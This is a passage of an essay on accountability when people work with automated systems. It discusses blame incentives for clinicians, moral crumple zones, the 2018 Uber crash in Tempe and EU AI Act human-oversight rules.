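The user of the hypothetical computer consultant is responsible for the outcome but can in practice only accept or reject a finished answer. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind", in which users either reject everything or give up the decision. He cited earlier reports of the same bind among users of decision aids without AI and among industrial plant operators whom automation had turned into supervisors.

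Some simple algebra shows how one nurse could fall into either habit. Suppose she thinks the software is wrong about a patient with probability p. If she overrides it and it was right, she suffers an amount of blame A. If she follows it and it was wrong, she suffers B. A nurse who wanted only to avoid blame would override when:

p > A / (A + B)

If a hospital blames a clinician five times as heavily for wrongly overriding the software as for wrongly trusting it, she overrides only when she is more than 83% sure that the software is wrong. If it blames her five times as heavily for wrongly trusting the software, she overrides whenever she is more than 17% sure. If the two mistakes harm patients equally, the best threshold for patients is 50%.

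The nurse's skill and the software are the same in all three cases, so a hospital's disciplinary rules are part of the coupling between person and machine, and the hospital could test them as it tests an alarm threshold. Supporters of the joint view can give this answer from their own premise. But it only identifies the rule under which nurses and software catch the most patients. Punishing one nurse at random every month might make everyone more attentive, but it would still be unjust.

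### Whether a joint system hides who is accountable

Shneiderman's complaint that the word "teammate" obscures human responsibility also applies to describing a human and a machine as one joint system, if this leads people to treat the pair as the party that acted. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson make a related argument about the word "collaboration", summarised in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn. They argue that collaborators are supposed to have similar status, including comparable moral agency or responsibility, which current AI systems lack. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues a goal, but some human always chose the goal.

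Some writers do treat a person and an AI agent as jointly accountable. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* takes accountability to mean, fundamentally, being able to explain one's behaviour, and on that basis accepts "the accountability of the joint system". But the encyclopedia definition it starts from also mentions an authority that can reward or punish. A nurse and her software might together be able to explain why they missed a patient, but only the nurse can be punished by losing her licence.

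The critics are right that a clinician and their software at the bedside cannot be held responsible as a pair, but the idea of a responsible joint system makes more sense at a larger scale. A hospital, with its staff and software, is also a joint cognitive system, and a court can fine it. Whether a joint system can be held responsible therefore depends on where the analyst draws its boundary.

In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman also argue against holding machines accountable. Other contributors to the exchange describe language models as closer to collaborators than to tools, but Botvinick and Gershman argue that only humans currently have ultimate control over their own actions and voluntarily submit to a system that regulates them. They would therefore keep human scientists in charge of key decisions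 in science and accountable for them. Because their argument ties accountability to control, it makes it harder to justify holding a person responsible when she had little control over what happened.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines that mismatch. Elish uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed the aircraft to the pilots. At one point, two pilots were moving their control sticks in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew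 that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover the handover, so if an accident happens during it, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

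Her argument is a problem for the tool framing, because calling a machine a tool implies that its user is responsible, as Miller blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer. But she is equally critical of the assurance that a "human in the loop" shares control with the computer. She also doesn't think operators always take the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer.

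People may hold an AI partly responsible even when they call it a tool. In an experiment reported in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants read scenarios involving an AI assistant that either spoke or gave only tactile signals, such as a vibrating steering wheel. They assigned the AI a share of the responsibility, although they mostly described it afterwards as a tool. These were judgements about written scenarios, but they suggest that calling software a tool does not guarantee that people will hold its users and makers fully responsible.

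Supporters of the joint view reply more simply to the charge that it blurs accountability, arguing that explaining a failure and assigning blame for it are separate tasks, which societies often give to separate institutions.

### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

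| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
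| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is still moving at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Several of Uber's design decisions contributed to this sequence. Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. If the software's permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it did not brake hard to soften the impact. The engineers were relying on the operator to intervene in an emergency.

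The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people become less vigilant as they get used to a machine that works. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber could check recordings of its operators but rarely did. It had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019), which noted that Uber's rival Cruise used two.

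The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

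Only the operator faced criminal charges. Within days of the crash, according to Elish, the Tempe police chief told a newspaper that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

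She fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only in part. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who were struggling to understand what was happening, she had a working brake pedal, a steering wheel and a clear duty to watch the road, and she chose to watch something else. But her negligence does not reduce Uber's blame for putting a lone, rarely checked person in that seat, because blame is not a fixed amount that the parties have to divide. Even if the prosecution was justified, it could still have left out most of what engineers needed to correct. The NTSB's account was more complete, but it could not establish whom a court should punish.

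The NTSB's account also shows how hard it is to separate explanation from blame. It covered the software, the staffing, the company and the state, but it listed the operator's lapse as the cause and everything else as contributing factors. A reader looking for someone to blame would find her named first.

### What engineers would have changed

A strict defender of the tool framing would have objected to the operator's job itself, since nobody uses a tool by watching it for hours in case it fails. They would have kept her driving, with automation to support her. The Volvo already had equipment that warned the driver of a collision and braked if she did nothing. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements.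 Its equipment avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The tool framing is useful for a car on sale to the public, but less so for testing a driverless car, which has to drive itself at some stage.

Defenders of the teammate framing would have focused on the information the car did not give the operator. For about four seconds it had detected something it could not classify consistently, which a human co-driver would have mentioned. Engineers who wanted the car and operator to back each other up would have made the car signal its uncertainty or slow down, and respond when the operator looked away. But an alert for every doubtful object might have sounded so often that operators learned to ignore it, which is the problem Sorkin and Woods analysed.

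Supporters of the joint view would have tested the car and operator together before allowing them on public roads. On a closed track, engineers could have placed a dummy with a bicycle in the car's path after twenty uneventful minutes of driving, then counted how often the car and crew avoided it with one operator and with two. Such a test could have exposed the flaw in relying on an operator to stay vigilant in a job that made vigilance difficult. It would also have shown that an alert 0.2 seconds before impact leaves no time to evaluate, choose and act. If the analysts had included Uber's supervisors in the system, they would have examined why nobody was reviewing the recordings.

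Uber's changes after the crash fit all three approaches. The company made Volvo's collision warning and braking available while the car drove itself. It restored the second operator and installed cameras that sound a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. It also changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent the crash. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune reported. This is Uber's estimate of its own product, and it does not cover how the new car performs with its operators.

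The three approaches recommend different priorities, so the choice between them mattered. The joint approach adds a way to test any of these changes by experiment, but it does not address whether the operator, the engineers or the managers should have been taken to court.

### Human oversight in European law

Legislators have to settle accountability before an accident happens, and the European Union has done so partly by requiring a human overseer. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and interpret its output, and they must be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. This requirement presupposes that the overseer is separate from the machine, so it is closer to the tool framing than to the other two.

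The requirement is not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk by their use, such as those for screening job applicants, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

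Morey, Rayo and Woods object in AI Frontiers that the Act does not examine how AI changes an overseer's judgement. This is slightly unfair to Article 14, under which overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But awareness may not help much. The nurses in Morey, Rayo and Woods's experiment could disregard the predictions, yet misleading ones still distorted their judgement. A supplier could give an overseer every power on the article's list without showing that she catches any mistakes.

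The Tempe car illustrates the gap, although the Act leaves most vehicle safety to separate legislation. The operator formally had full authority over the car, because she could override the software at any time by steering, braking or pressing a red knob, but in the last second she had almost no control over it.

Supporters of the joint view could improve the rule by requiring suppliers to test overseers on cases where the system is wrong and to report how many errors they catch. Legislators would still need a reason to make a named person responsible, and joint performance may not provide one. If tests showed that overseers made a system less accurate, a legislator might keep them for reasons outside the joint view, either because citizens are entitled to a human decision or because someone has to answer for it.

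### Who chooses the measure

Testing overseers also requires an agreed measure of success. In the earlier illustration of overnight monitoring, a nurse with time for 100 checks caught the most patients, 12.4 of the 20 who were deteriorating, when the alarm's threshold was 1.5. She might prefer 2.0, which would cut her alarms from 79 to 32, although she and the alarm together would catch only 9.0 patients. A supplier worried about lawsuits might prefer 0.5, because the alarm would then miss only 1.3 patients and the hospital would have to explain any others who were missed. Patients might also want 0.5, but with enough staff to check 400 alarms, which would raise the number caught to 16.8.

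All of them could say they were designing for joint performance. The calculation shows the trade-off between money and lives, but someone with authority over the budget decides whether 4.4 more patients a night are worth the extra wages.

Cognitive systems engineers discuss purposes but say little about this kind of conflict. Hollnagel and Woods allow that both people and organisations have purposes, but do not say which should prevail when a nurse wants a manageable night and her employer wants a smaller payroll. Woods wrote in 1985 that good advice helps the user achieve "his or her goals", and that the human's role is to achieve "total system performance objectives". He did not discuss what happens when these differ, or who sets the objectives.

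Woods had nevertheless noticed a conflict between developers' interests and how well a user and a program perform together. Developers of commercial expert systems told him they were reluctant to explain their programs' answers, because a series of explanations might help competitors copy the product. Some makers of diagnostic programs feared that good explanations would teach users enough to leave and set up as rivals. But explanations also make it easier for users to catch bad answers. Woods treated the conflict as a commercial pressure on design and did not suggest who should overrule the developer.

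In the summary that CASSIS published, Evans, Robbins and Bryson, who criticise the term "collaboration", describe workplace AI as primarily an extension of capital, not labour, and expect employers to own and operate most people's AI "co-workers". The person who chose the AI's goals may have different interests from the person working with it. A reviewer who is told that she and a coding agent form one system might reasonably ask whether the system's goal is good software or her employer's target for merged changes. Her employer can change that target without consulting her, and the agent will pursue the new one.

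Some of the people affected do not work with the machine. By Hollnagel and Woods's boundary rule, Herzberg was part of the environment of the car and its operator, because she mattered to them and they could not control her. She had no say in how Uber weighed a false alarm against a missed pedestrian. Arizona's officials could have spoken for people like her. But when Uber began testing there, the state required only that somebody be able to direct the car if necessary, and companies did not have to apply for a permit. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit an application explaining how they would manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. That would give someone other than the developer a say in what counts as good enough.
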